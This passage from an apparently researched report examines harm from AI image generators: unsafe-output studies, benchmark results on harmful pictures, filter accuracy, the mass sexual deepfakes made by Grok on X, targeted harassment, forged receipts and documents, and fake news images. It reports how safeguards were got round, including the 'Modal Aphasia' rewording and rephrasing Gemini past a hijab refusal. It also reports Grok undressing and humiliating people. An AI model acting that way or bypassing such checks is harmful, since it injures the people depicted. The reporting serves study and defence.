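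The unsafe rate depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data, not their number. The model trained on the original collection, which had 96,000 unsafe pictures among eight million, had an unsafe rate of 20.6 percent. When the same 96,000 were among only one million, the rate was 26.2 percent.

On safe prompts the rate stayed around 1 percent in every version, which Friedrich and colleagues attributed to classifier noise. So the difference affects people who seek out harmful pictures, or who use prompts written by someone who did, much more than ordinary users. The overall rates would be far lower on everyday prompts, because 90 percent of the test prompts were adversarial.

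The 16.6 percent that remains without any unsafe training pictures is the result most relevant to faithfulness. Friedrich and colleagues suspected mislabelled data, but removing every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6 percent. Training on real photographs instead of synthetic pictures raised it to 23.1 percent. They conclude that the network can probably compose an unsafe scene from parts that are harmless on their own. A generator that has learned to depict people, knives and red liquid separately can combine them when prompted. Faithfulness tests such as GenEval measure the same ability with objects such as cups and books.

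This ability is unreliable, so repeating a prompt can produce an unsafe result even when the first attempt doesn't. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 test prompts 16 times each on the version trained without unsafe pictures. About 57 percent of the prompts never gave an unsafe result, 40 percent did so on some attempts and 2 percent did so every time. Although about 16 percent of the pictures were unsafe, more than 40 percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture.

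The text encoder also affects the unsafe rate. With no unsafe pictures in training, replacing the standard encoder with CLIP lowered the rate from 16.6 to 14.7 percent, and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to remove unsafe meanings, lowered it to 9.6 percent. In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed most of the remaining problem to the encoder. For the later version, they looked for a single "unsafe direction" in the encoder's numbers and removed it, but the rate did not fall. They now mainly suspect the network that draws the picture.

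Filtering the training data barely changed measured image quality. The model's FID, which compares generated pictures as a group with real ones (lower is better), was 27.9 with the original data and 28.1 with the filtered data. Its CLIPScore was 0.260 with the original data and 0.261 with the filtered data. These scores suggest that general appearance held up, but they are little evidence about faithfulness, since the filtered model could have become worse at getting the number or position of objects right with hardly any change in either score.

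At six points a year for a little more than three years, the rise since 2022 is about 20 points. Going from no unsafe training pictures to 9.6 percent added just under 10 points, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at about 27 percent unsafe output. A growing share of unsafe training data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend. The comparison is loose, because the 17 models have different designs and the change from synthetic pictures to photographs alone moved the rate by several points. Better prompt following may have contributed to the rise, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

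The unsafe rate also rose when Friedrich and colleagues further trained the version that had been trained without unsafe pictures. They used about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which four classifiers had labelled safe. The rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, roughly as much as if 5 percent of the original training data had been unsafe. They suggest that the extra training made the model more capable and realistic, which would also make its harmful pictures more recognisable. The first version of the paper lists better prompt following as another possible cause of the rise across models, but they did not measure its effect separately for either rise.

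Two of their results fit less well with the idea that better generators are more dangerous. Tripling the model's size left its unsafe rate almost unchanged, at 16.3 percent without unsafe training data. The rate also fell during training, from 33.5 percent after a quarter of the steps to 15.6 percent by the end, for the version without unsafe data on a sample of the prompts. Half-trained models draw poorly, and a classifier may mistake a distorted body for an injured one, so poor image quality can apparently raise an unsafe rate as well as lower it.

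### Training a generator to please

The most direct test would be to train a generator to follow prompts more closely and measure its unsafe output before and after. The closest published experiments use generators trained on people's preferences, which reflect both faithfulness to the prompt and taste.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes such training on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of users' choices between pairs of pictures. On prompts from that dataset, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose from 4.4 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 5.4 percent after training. An alternative method raised it to 5.8 percent. On a milder set of prompts, both methods raised it from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. The increases are small, and the dataset contains some sexual images, so the models may simply have learned that its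 users liked them.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) suggests that scoring networks can themselves be a source of harm. The researchers adjusted the starting noise of pictures only to raise their score on PickScore, a network that predicts people's preferences. The pictures became more sexualised, especially those of women, and the rate of flagged pictures rose by up to 25 percent. Adding nudity that the prompt didn't request is also unfaithful to the prompt, so in this case harm and unfaithfulness increased together.

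Training can also lower unsafe output if the reward is different. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with group comparisons, like Flow-GRPO, the method that sharply raised counting scores. It shifts an unsafe prompt towards a safe alternative before scoring how well the picture matches. This rewards the generator for departing from what the user wrote, but only on unsafe prompts. The paper reports better safety with no loss of the model's original capabilities.

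*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) warns in its impact statement that better-aligned generation can increase misuse such as impersonation and propaganda. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above rewarded faithfulness alone, and Friedrich and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### From the bare model to the service

Leng, Giakoumoglou, Friedrich and their colleagues mostly tested models without filters, and a deployed service can behave very differently. Leng and colleagues also tested DALL-E 2, an old OpenAI model available only behind the company's filters, and found an unsafe rate of 1.0 percent on the long prompts, compared with 35.0 percent for FLUX.1-schnell, an open diffusion model. They count both results as evidence that diffusion models are safer, but DALL-E 2's low rate mostly reflects its filters.

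*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial, mostly recent generators on 669 prompts for pictures that are harmful because of how people can use them, such as forged records, imitation app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Three language models gave each picture two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well it matched the prompt and one for how fully it realised the intended harm. The table shows six of the generators. Its last column is the share of prompts that the service did not refuse, multiplied by the share of pictures that scored above 4 for harm. This assumes that every accepted prompt produced a picture.

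| Generator | Refused (%) | Match with prompt (1–5) | Pictures above 4 for harm (%) | Such pictures per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4 | 4.64 | 94.6 | 895 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5 | 4.62 | 85.6 | 834 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.1 | 4.57 | 78.6 | 778 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5 | 4.09 | 38.4 | 375 |
| Nano Banana | 2.7 | 4.01 | 24.8 | 241 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.5 | 3.73 | 16.6 | 165 |

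GPT Image 2 refused about 12 times as often as Wan 2.7 Image but still produced more than five times as many strongly harmful pictures. Google's two models are a closer comparison because they refused about equally often. The share of pictures scoring above 4 rose from 24.8 percent for Nano Banana to 85.6 percent for Nano Banana Pro.

Across all 11 generators, the rank correlation between matching the prompt and realising the harm was 0.96. This is partly true by definition, or nearly so, because the prompts asked for something harmful and the same judges gave both scores. People's ratings of 300 pictures agreed well with the automatic ones, so the scores are not arbitrary. The correlation could still have been absent if the most capable services had refused most of the requests or softened the pictures.

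Models that follow prompts about equally well can still differ in how often they produce harmful pictures. Seedream 4.5 and Seedream 5.0 Lite scored 4.06 and 4.09 for faithfulness, but 58.6 percent of Seedream 4.5's pictures scored above 4 for harm, compared with 38.4 percent for the newer Seedream 5.0 Lite.

### Can better understanding help the safeguards?

A model that understands a harmful request well enough to draw it may also understand it well enough to decline, or to answer with a harmless picture, as one mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 does. If so, the progress that raises the share rendered as asked could also lower the share accepted and the share missed, and total harmful output might fall.

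*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) reports that multimodal models were very good at judging whether generated pictures were harmful. Its method uses these judgements to build a safer codebook of visual fragments, which reduced harmful output without a significant loss of quality.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for general-purpose models as filters. They tested filters on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. Five specialised safety classifiers, which received only the picture, caught between 1.6 and 44.0 percent of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4, a language model that also reads images, caught 62.6 percent when given only a general safety policy and 90.8 percent when told to check separate conditions. These included whether the content was harmful in substance and whether the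 layout helped someone use it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters, improved from 49.8 to 80.4 percent with the same method.

If GPT-5.4 caught 90.8 percent of the 895 strongly harmful pictures from GPT Image 2, about 82 would remain, half as many as Wan 2.7 Image produced without the extra filter. Better understanding could therefore more than offset the effect of better rendering. The filter wrongly flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be up to about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a company that makes 4 billion pictures a week could wrongly block 60 million of them.

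A weaker filter gives much less protection. On the long prompts, the filter that Leng and colleagues switched on reduced the unsafe rate from 61.3 to 44.3 percent for Janus Pro and from 28.0 to 19.0 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It removed only about 30 percent of each model's unsafe pictures, so Janus Pro, which followed the prompts better, still delivered more than twice as many.

A model can also understand in words what it shouldn't draw and still draw it. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes an experiment that used feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers trained a multimodal model to refuse requests for pictures of feet, and it refused 89 percent of them. But it could still draw feet, and the researchers could get these pictures by avoiding the familiar words, because its refusals depended mainly on the wording of the request.

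If a model has open weights and no filter, the share missed is 100 percent. If it also hasn't learned to refuse, the share accepted is 100 percent too. In the invented example, raising the share rendered from 20 to 95 percent then increases the number of harmful pictures from 2,000 to 9,500.

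## How did photo editing bring sexual deepfakes to a mass scale?

Sexual deepfakes are older than today's image generators. The face-swapping programs that spread online from late 2017 typically needed hundreds of pictures of a person's face and many hours of training, and even then could only put that face on someone else's body in an existing video. Few people apart from celebrities had that many usable pictures online. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, cites university researchers' figures for MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person.

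Apps that undress people in photographs appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These apps needed only one picture, but they had few other functions, and users had to go looking for them.

A general-purpose image editor also needs only one photograph and a sentence describing the change. It keeps whatever the user didn't ask it to alter, so the result shows the person's real face, hair and bedroom wallpaper. The model has no information about what is under the person's clothes, so it invents a plausible body based on those in its training data.

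The precision that companies advertise for ordinary pictures also lets an editor change a person's clothes without altering their face, so the person stays recognizable. Open-ended instructions also let a user choose a pose, prop or costume, and ask for more extreme changes after seeing the first result.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It has its own app and website, and an account on Musk's social network X, where people can mention it under a post and get a public reply. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on the website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Users on X were already asking the account to undress people, and these requests increased through December.

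On 29 December, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reported. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a woman's undressed body superimposed on a SpaceX rocket. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold increase. They put the peak at nearly 600,000 images a day.

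X restricted the account's image generation to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January in some reports. AI Forensics found that verified users had requested 22 percent of the images before this change and nearly all of them afterwards. The number of images fell considerably, but subscribers could still use the account to undress strangers in photos.

On 14 January, with several governments investigating and Malaysia and Indonesia blocking Grok, X announced a further restriction. No user, paying or not, could now use Grok's account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also promised to stop Grok generating pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing wherever such pictures were illegal. Because the rule for Grok's account bans all such edits, X does not have to check whether the person pictured consented, but users also cannot edit their own holiday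 photos in this way.

### How many images?

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many sexualised images Grok's account had posted.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images in the period | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
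| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The two extra days in CCDH's period explain little of the gap, because Grok posted far fewer images before 31 December. More of it comes from whom each count included. The Independent gives CCDH's figure for women as almost two million, close to the other count's minimum of 1.8 million.

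The two also measured sexual content differently. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and staff then checked a selection by hand. Its article links to OpenAI's moderation model, which flags sexual content but may well not flag an ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. That definition would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that CCDH used a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify the images.

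According to CCDH figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the classifier marked 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. With a random sample of that size, chance would shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way. Classifier mistakes matter much more. If it wrongly marked one in twenty of the sampled images as sexualised, the total would be too high by about 230,000.

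The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, which it scaled up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging age from a picture.

A third count has circulated in two versions. Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal* reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while TechSpot reported thousands of undressing images every hour. The hourly version is more believable because the newspaper's estimate equals about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour.

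Neither of the main estimates shows how many of the pictures were deepfakes made without consent. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts and did not try to determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The newspaper also judged only the finished images. Some of the people shown had certainly agreed, since Indicator noticed adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention. Some of the "people" in those posts were AI-generated.

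The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts collected by a doctoral student at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That share can't be applied to the three million images, because the sample was small and may have favoured abusive posts. But the finding makes it unlikely that performers promoting themselves account for most of the total.

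### Why Grok?

The number of harmful pictures a service delivers depends on factors such as the number of attempts and the filters. On X, several of these factors changed or went wrong at once, and the evidence only partly shows how much each one contributed.

Producing sexual deepfakes at a mass scale required editing tools that kept the person in the photograph recognizable. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters tested Grok in January with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In some of the cases they counted as failures, Grok returned pictures of different, apparently AI-generated people, which are of little use to someone who wants to humiliate a colleague.

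Editing skill doesn't explain why so many sexual deepfakes came from Grok. The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Google, at least, was not behind in ability. A later comparison of commercial generators by Zhu and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana Pro followed written prompts about as well as a newer Grok model, although it did not test photo editing.

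Safeguards at Grok's rivals also failed at times. Indicator notes that WIRED found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make nonconsensual sexual images. Outsiders cannot compare those chatbots' totals with Grok's, because they return images privately, while Grok's account posted them where researchers could count them.

The clearest difference was in the checks on requests. AI Forensics found that simple prompts worked, so users did not have to get round any safeguard. Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that Grok's published instructions included a direction to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That reply fits poorly with AI Forensics' finding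 that simple prompts were enough.

The public reply button also made misuse easier. A user could ask Grok to edit a photograph by replying to the victim's post, without saving and uploading the image. The result appeared below the original, where the victim would see it and other users could copy the request. For *Grok Unleashed*, the data report behind the AI Forensics brief, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Replies made up 95.3 percent of them, and 97.5 percent of those replies were under another person's post. At least a quarter of all the posts asked for an image.

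Indicator quotes a deepfake maker in a Telegram group who complained that so many people using Grok under women's posts would ruin it, and that it "should be done in private groups". Grok's app and website, where pictures were private unless the user shared them, produced more explicit material than its X account. The reply button therefore explains the visibility of the episode and the harassment better than it explains what Grok could make.

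Promotion by the owner is the hardest cause to isolate. The fourteenfold rise began on the day of Musk's bikini picture, when the editing feature was only two days old and requests had already been growing for weeks. Musk kept promoting Grok afterwards. Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory posts about it that he published or reshared on 7 and 8 January. Indicator also cites a CNN report that he had expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation at a meeting before the surge.

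Hugging Face, a website where people share open AI models and run small apps built on them, shows that unfiltered image editors attract sexual requests even without a famous owner or a reply button. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the site's most prominent image-editing apps with one plain request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven of the top nine complied. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an editing app that the group put up to record requests without producing any pictures. The app received 1,081 submissions in a week. Nothing marked it as meant for adult content, but 73 percent of the requests were sexual.

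People evidently try to undress others with any photo editor that might allow it, even without encouragement. However, a thousand requests a week is far fewer than half a million images a day. Missing filters best explain why Grok accepted requests that its rivals refused, but the scale came from putting the tool inside a large social network and publicising it.

Grok's output was also much larger than the public collections of older deepfakes. At the newspaper's estimated rate, the account would have posted 43,000 sexualised images of women, as many as MrDeepfakes had videos, in a little over five hours. The two are not equivalent, since a video takes more work than a still picture and most of Grok's images stopped short of full nudity. Dedicated undressing services are a fairer comparison, but their output is mostly private. Indicator says they reach millions of people and make millions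 in revenue, so they may produce a great many images that nobody counts.

### Did the blocks hold?

The restrictions had a clear effect on Grok's public account. People in minimal attire appeared in about half the images that AI Forensics sampled between 25 December and 1 January, but in fewer than 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. Part of the drop may have come from the change in users, since only subscribers could still make requests. Later that month, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

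The app, the website and the private chatbot behaved differently. Between 14 and 16 January, the Reuters reporters asked the chatbot 55 times to show people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and it complied 45 times. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. A filter could have detected the lack of consent from the wording of these requests.

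The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January and got sexualised pictures in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67 percent, down from 82 percent. With so few attempts, the drop could be chance. The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't show whether Grok would have refused those.

Several news organisations checked later in the year:

- Some weeks after the January block, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the changes stopped the more obvious requests but that users could get round them.
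- In April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised AI images of real women that people had posted to X in the previous month.
- In June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of this material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Rival services blocked the same kind of prompt, although Gemini gave mixed results.

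These reports show that the safeguards still let some images through, but they don't show how often, because they rely on dozens of images that people searched for. The rate could have fallen by 99 percent since January and still left enough for a reporter to find. Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence by June that the new limits were effective, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. SpaceX Super Intelligence could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many such requests it receives and how many it blocks.

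The most recent test, which the Guardian published on 1 October 2026, suggests that Grok had improved at refusing direct requests. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), a reporter uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab to several chatbots. Grok and ChatGPT both refused to remove a woman's dress, but Grok then offered a "less explicit version" that might show underwear or a partial reveal.

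Both Gemini and ChatGPT removed the hijab. Gemini at first refused, saying it couldn't remove clothing or head coverings without consent, but it produced a picture of the woman with her hair uncovered when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. ChatGPT's explanation for treating a hijab differently from a dress was that a hijab covers only the head, whereas removing a dress would leave the person undressed. The safeguards evidently depended on how much skin the picture would show. For a woman who never appears in public without a hijab, an edited photograph of her bare head can also be a violation, and nudity filters aren't designed to block it.

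### Who is in the pictures, and what happens to them?

When deepfakes required hundreds of photographs, they mostly showed famous people. Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok's account made between 25 December and 1 January and found recognisable public figures in only 6 percent. The rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. An AI model labelled the images and may have missed lesser-known politicians and performers, but hardly enough of them to change the overall result.

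Women made up 81 percent of the people shown in minimal attire. Across the whole sample, women looked younger than men, with a median apparent age of 22.5 against 31.5, and 92 percent of the women appeared to be under 30. About 83 percent of the people requesting images seemed to be men, judging by profile pictures and first names, although most accounts had neither a visible face nor a usable name. AI Forensics also repeats a figure from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a consumer website, that 99 percent of deepfakes target women and girls, but this is a poor guide to what people make with today's editors. On Hugging Face, women were the subjects of 95 percent of the pictures people submitted to the test app.

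Some users targeted women's religion or culture. In a review of 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January, described in WIRED's *Grok is being used to mock and strip women*, about 5 percent showed women stripped of religious or cultural clothing, such as hijabs and saris, or made to wear it. Counting only bare skin would miss the images in which users added clothing to mock someone.

Children make up a small share of every dataset. Bouchaud manually checked the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample. CCDH found a share of about 0.5 percent, using a later period and a broader definition. About 6.7 percent of the sexual requests to the Hugging Face test app targeted a minor, or roughly 50 requests in a week. Red Hot Cyber reports that Grok users altered ordinary school photographs of girls to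 show them in bikinis.

We can't tell from these figures how common sexual deepfakes are among schoolchildren. They count pictures or requests on a particular service, so they miss a pupil who makes a fake of a classmate in a private app and sends it to a group chat. Researchers have to ask pupils directly to measure that, and even then some victims won't know that a picture exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) covers the material that the British organisation's analysts find and remove from the internet. AI-generated images are still a comparatively small share of that material, but the foundation says their volume and severity have grown exponentially.

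Evidence on the effects comes mainly from victims' accounts. Conger and colleagues quote a post from 5 January in which one woman told Grok "I didn't give you my permission" and demanded that it delete a sexualised picture of her. WIRED reported that some people had stayed away from online platforms after others stole their likeness or harassed them. These accounts show that the harm is real, but not how many victims stay offline, how long the distress lasts or whether a fake in a bikini affects people differently from an explicit one.

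The requests show that sexual interest was not the only motive. Bouchaud documents a thread in which a teenager posted a picture of herself and asked to be shown as a ballerina. Other users asked Grok to undress her, to put her in a Nazi uniform and to give her a disability as an insult, and Grok complied each time. Indicator describes similar treatment of a Holocaust survivor and of a woman who had just been killed. A nudity filter would have stopped only some of these pictures.

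Removing the images afterwards gives victims limited relief. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH found that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still available on X on 15 January. X had promised to remove this category most clearly. Anyone with the original photograph can also make another fake. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over deepfakes of her. When WIRED looked at Grok's output again in June, she was among the women depicted.

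## What can harassers and forgers do with control over detail?

Some of the pictures Grok's users requested humiliated people without undressing them, such as one that put a teenager in a Nazi uniform. Such abuse depends on details that generators used to get wrong. A threat is more frightening when the victim recognises her face and clothes. A forged receipt needs legible prices, and a fake front page needs the newspaper's real layout.

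### Threats and false accusations

Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian activist group that campaigned in 2025 against video games glorifying sexual violence. Harassers responded with hundreds of posts aimed at her, including realistic pictures and videos of her violent death, according to The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a republished New York Times article. In some of the videos she wore a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier. She said details like this made the abuse feel like "a different kind of violation".

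A generator that can keep a person's face and clothes the same across pictures also lets a forger turn a single fake into a sequence. The pupil who faked a classmate's theft from a shop till could add pictures of the classmate walking in and leaving with the money, in the same uniform and light. The matching pictures may convince someone who would doubt a single one.

Harassers made personalised threats before these tools existed. In 2023 a judge in Florida received a video in which a figure who looked and walked like her was hacked and shot to death. Its maker probably built the likeness by hand, using the character editor in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5. Today's image editors can produce a likeness from one photograph. When New York Times reporters tested Grok, it readily added a bloody gunshot wound to a picture of a real person.

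The photograph can also come from a social network. Meta's generator Muse Image let users tag a public Instagram profile and make pictures with the faces in its posts, without notifying the account's owner, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*. Meta said it was removing the feature after a public backlash.

Fabricated scenes can also incriminate people. The Star also reports that a high school locked down in spring 2025 because of a deepfake video in which a student appeared to be armed. In September 2026, an X user posted a fake picture of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, posing with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026), a fact-check, found that early versions showed case and document numbers, as if the picture came from an official file. The numbers matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein records.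 An older generator would probably have smudged the numbers, making the picture look less like evidence.

Political campaigns also use fabricated scenes. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) describes scenes of defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in the 2026 American election cycle, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). That count covers any AI-generated material, so it probably includes some harmless backgrounds as well as false scenes. Raw Story reports that Republican campaigns and their allies ran many such ads, most of which did not disclose that AI had made the material.

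The evidence on private individuals consists almost entirely of single cases like Roper's, which show what harassers can do with the tools but not how many people do it.

### Harm that isn't visible in the picture

The finished picture of the classmate at the till could pass for a still from a school film, and nothing in it shows that the user plans to send it to the whole year group. An input filter examines the prompt and the uploaded photograph, but these don't show who will receive the picture either.

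Who sees a picture can matter as much as what it shows. A picture of a stranger standing outside an ordinary house would frighten only the person who lives there. In November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, former neighbours of Carmen Lau, an exiled Hong Kong activist, reportedly received letters in Maidenhead, England, containing sexual deepfakes of her. The choice of recipients made the pictures a means of intimidation, and no social network could have blocked them because they arrived by post.

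Roper's dealings with X show how hard it is to judge content without its context. X removed some of the pictures and accounts, but repeatedly told her that other posts depicting her violent death did not break its rules. When she posted some examples herself to expose the abuse, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore. A rule about gore applies equally to her posts and the harassers', even though her purpose was the opposite of theirs.

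Services could look for other signs, such as a prompt that states a hostile purpose or a user who keeps uploading another person's face. Checking for repeated uploads would also flag someone making a birthday album for a friend.

Some services instead restrict whom users can depict. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators for pictures or videos of fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT's 4o generator allowed about half the figures, and OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restrictive, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself. You can too*. A service can apply such restrictions without judging whether the scene is harmful. It can recognise a public figure such as a vice-president by name or face, but the classmate is not on any list of public figures.

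### Forged records

The best figures on forgery concern receipts. AppZen, which sells software for checking employees' expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025. Late that month, ChatGPT gained an image generator that could reliably produce text. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from a British accountants' institute, reports that AI accounted for about 14 percent of the fakes by the autumn. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* puts the share at 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026. That figure is a share of flagged fake receipts, not of all expense fraud as the headline says.

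The May figure is based on 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The receipts totalled $148,143, or about $850 per company. They averaged about $100, against $182 for older fakes made from templates, apparently because employees kept the amounts low enough for automatic approval. An AppZen executive quoted in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* said fakes were still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts. AppZen has a commercial interest in the problem, and part of the rise could come from its software getting better at recognising AI-generated receipts.

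Forged official documents need a convincing letterhead and longer stretches of correct text. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. One result was a fake federal memo that reported millions of ineligible voters (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). When the institute repeated its image tests in October, Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Some of the text was garbled, so readers still had a clue that the order was fake.

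There is less evidence on identity documents. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, used Google's Nano Banana Pro to generate a picture of a supposed Russian passport for the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Such a picture only has to convince people scrolling through social media, so the example doesn't show that a generated passport would get past a border guard or a bank that reads the chip.

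Fake news posts and front pages persuade largely through their layout, because readers recognise a newspaper by its typeface and masthead before they read the text. In August 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for posts imitating real news organisations, each carrying one of eight false claims. Three of the four complied, according to Notebookcheck. ChatGPT made almost all the posts and the most convincing ones, while Gemini imitated the New York Times and the BBC. Microsoft's Copilot added a visible AI label, and Meta AI refused the false claims.

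Forgeries like these also circulate outside tests. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Charlie Hebdo Cover On French Protests* (2026) debunked a viral cover, supposedly from the French satirical magazine, that showed protesters chanting "free Palestine" alongside "free iPhone". In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, carrying false claims about European leaders.

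A fake news photograph may need only a familiar face and one legible word. A picture that circulated in October 2026 showed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in front of a whiteboard plan that included the word "SPAIN". Without the lettering, it would have been an ordinary picture of a politician in an office. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) used an online detector to trace it to OpenAI's tools.

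An invisible watermark from Google's AI helped to expose the Merz picture. In October 2026 Google opened a public website that checks for such marks, but it recognises only pictures made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, as Novak notes in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026). Asking a chatbot is less reliable. Most of the chatbots that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact consulted said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window from a Ryanair accident was real.

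### How often do generators illustrate false news?

In a series of tests, NewsGuard's analysts have asked generators to illustrate false claims already spreading online. The table covers the tests for which NewsGuard published the number of claims.

| Date | Generator | False claims tested | Claims illustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | DALL-E | 20 | 2 |
| August 2024 | Midjourney | 20 | 9 |
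| August 2024 | Grok | 20 | 16 |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 (video) | 20 | 16 |
| December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 30 | 30 |

The numbers seem to rise over time, but the tests differ too much to establish a trend. NewsGuard used one set of claims for the three generators in 2024 and newer claims for the later tests. When testing Sora 2 for *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) left out claims about named public officials because OpenAI's rules already blocked videos of them. They also reworded rejected prompts up to twice. On the first attempt, Sora 2 illustrated 11 of the 20 claims, while Nano Banana Pro illustrated all 30. The samples are also small, so a result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.

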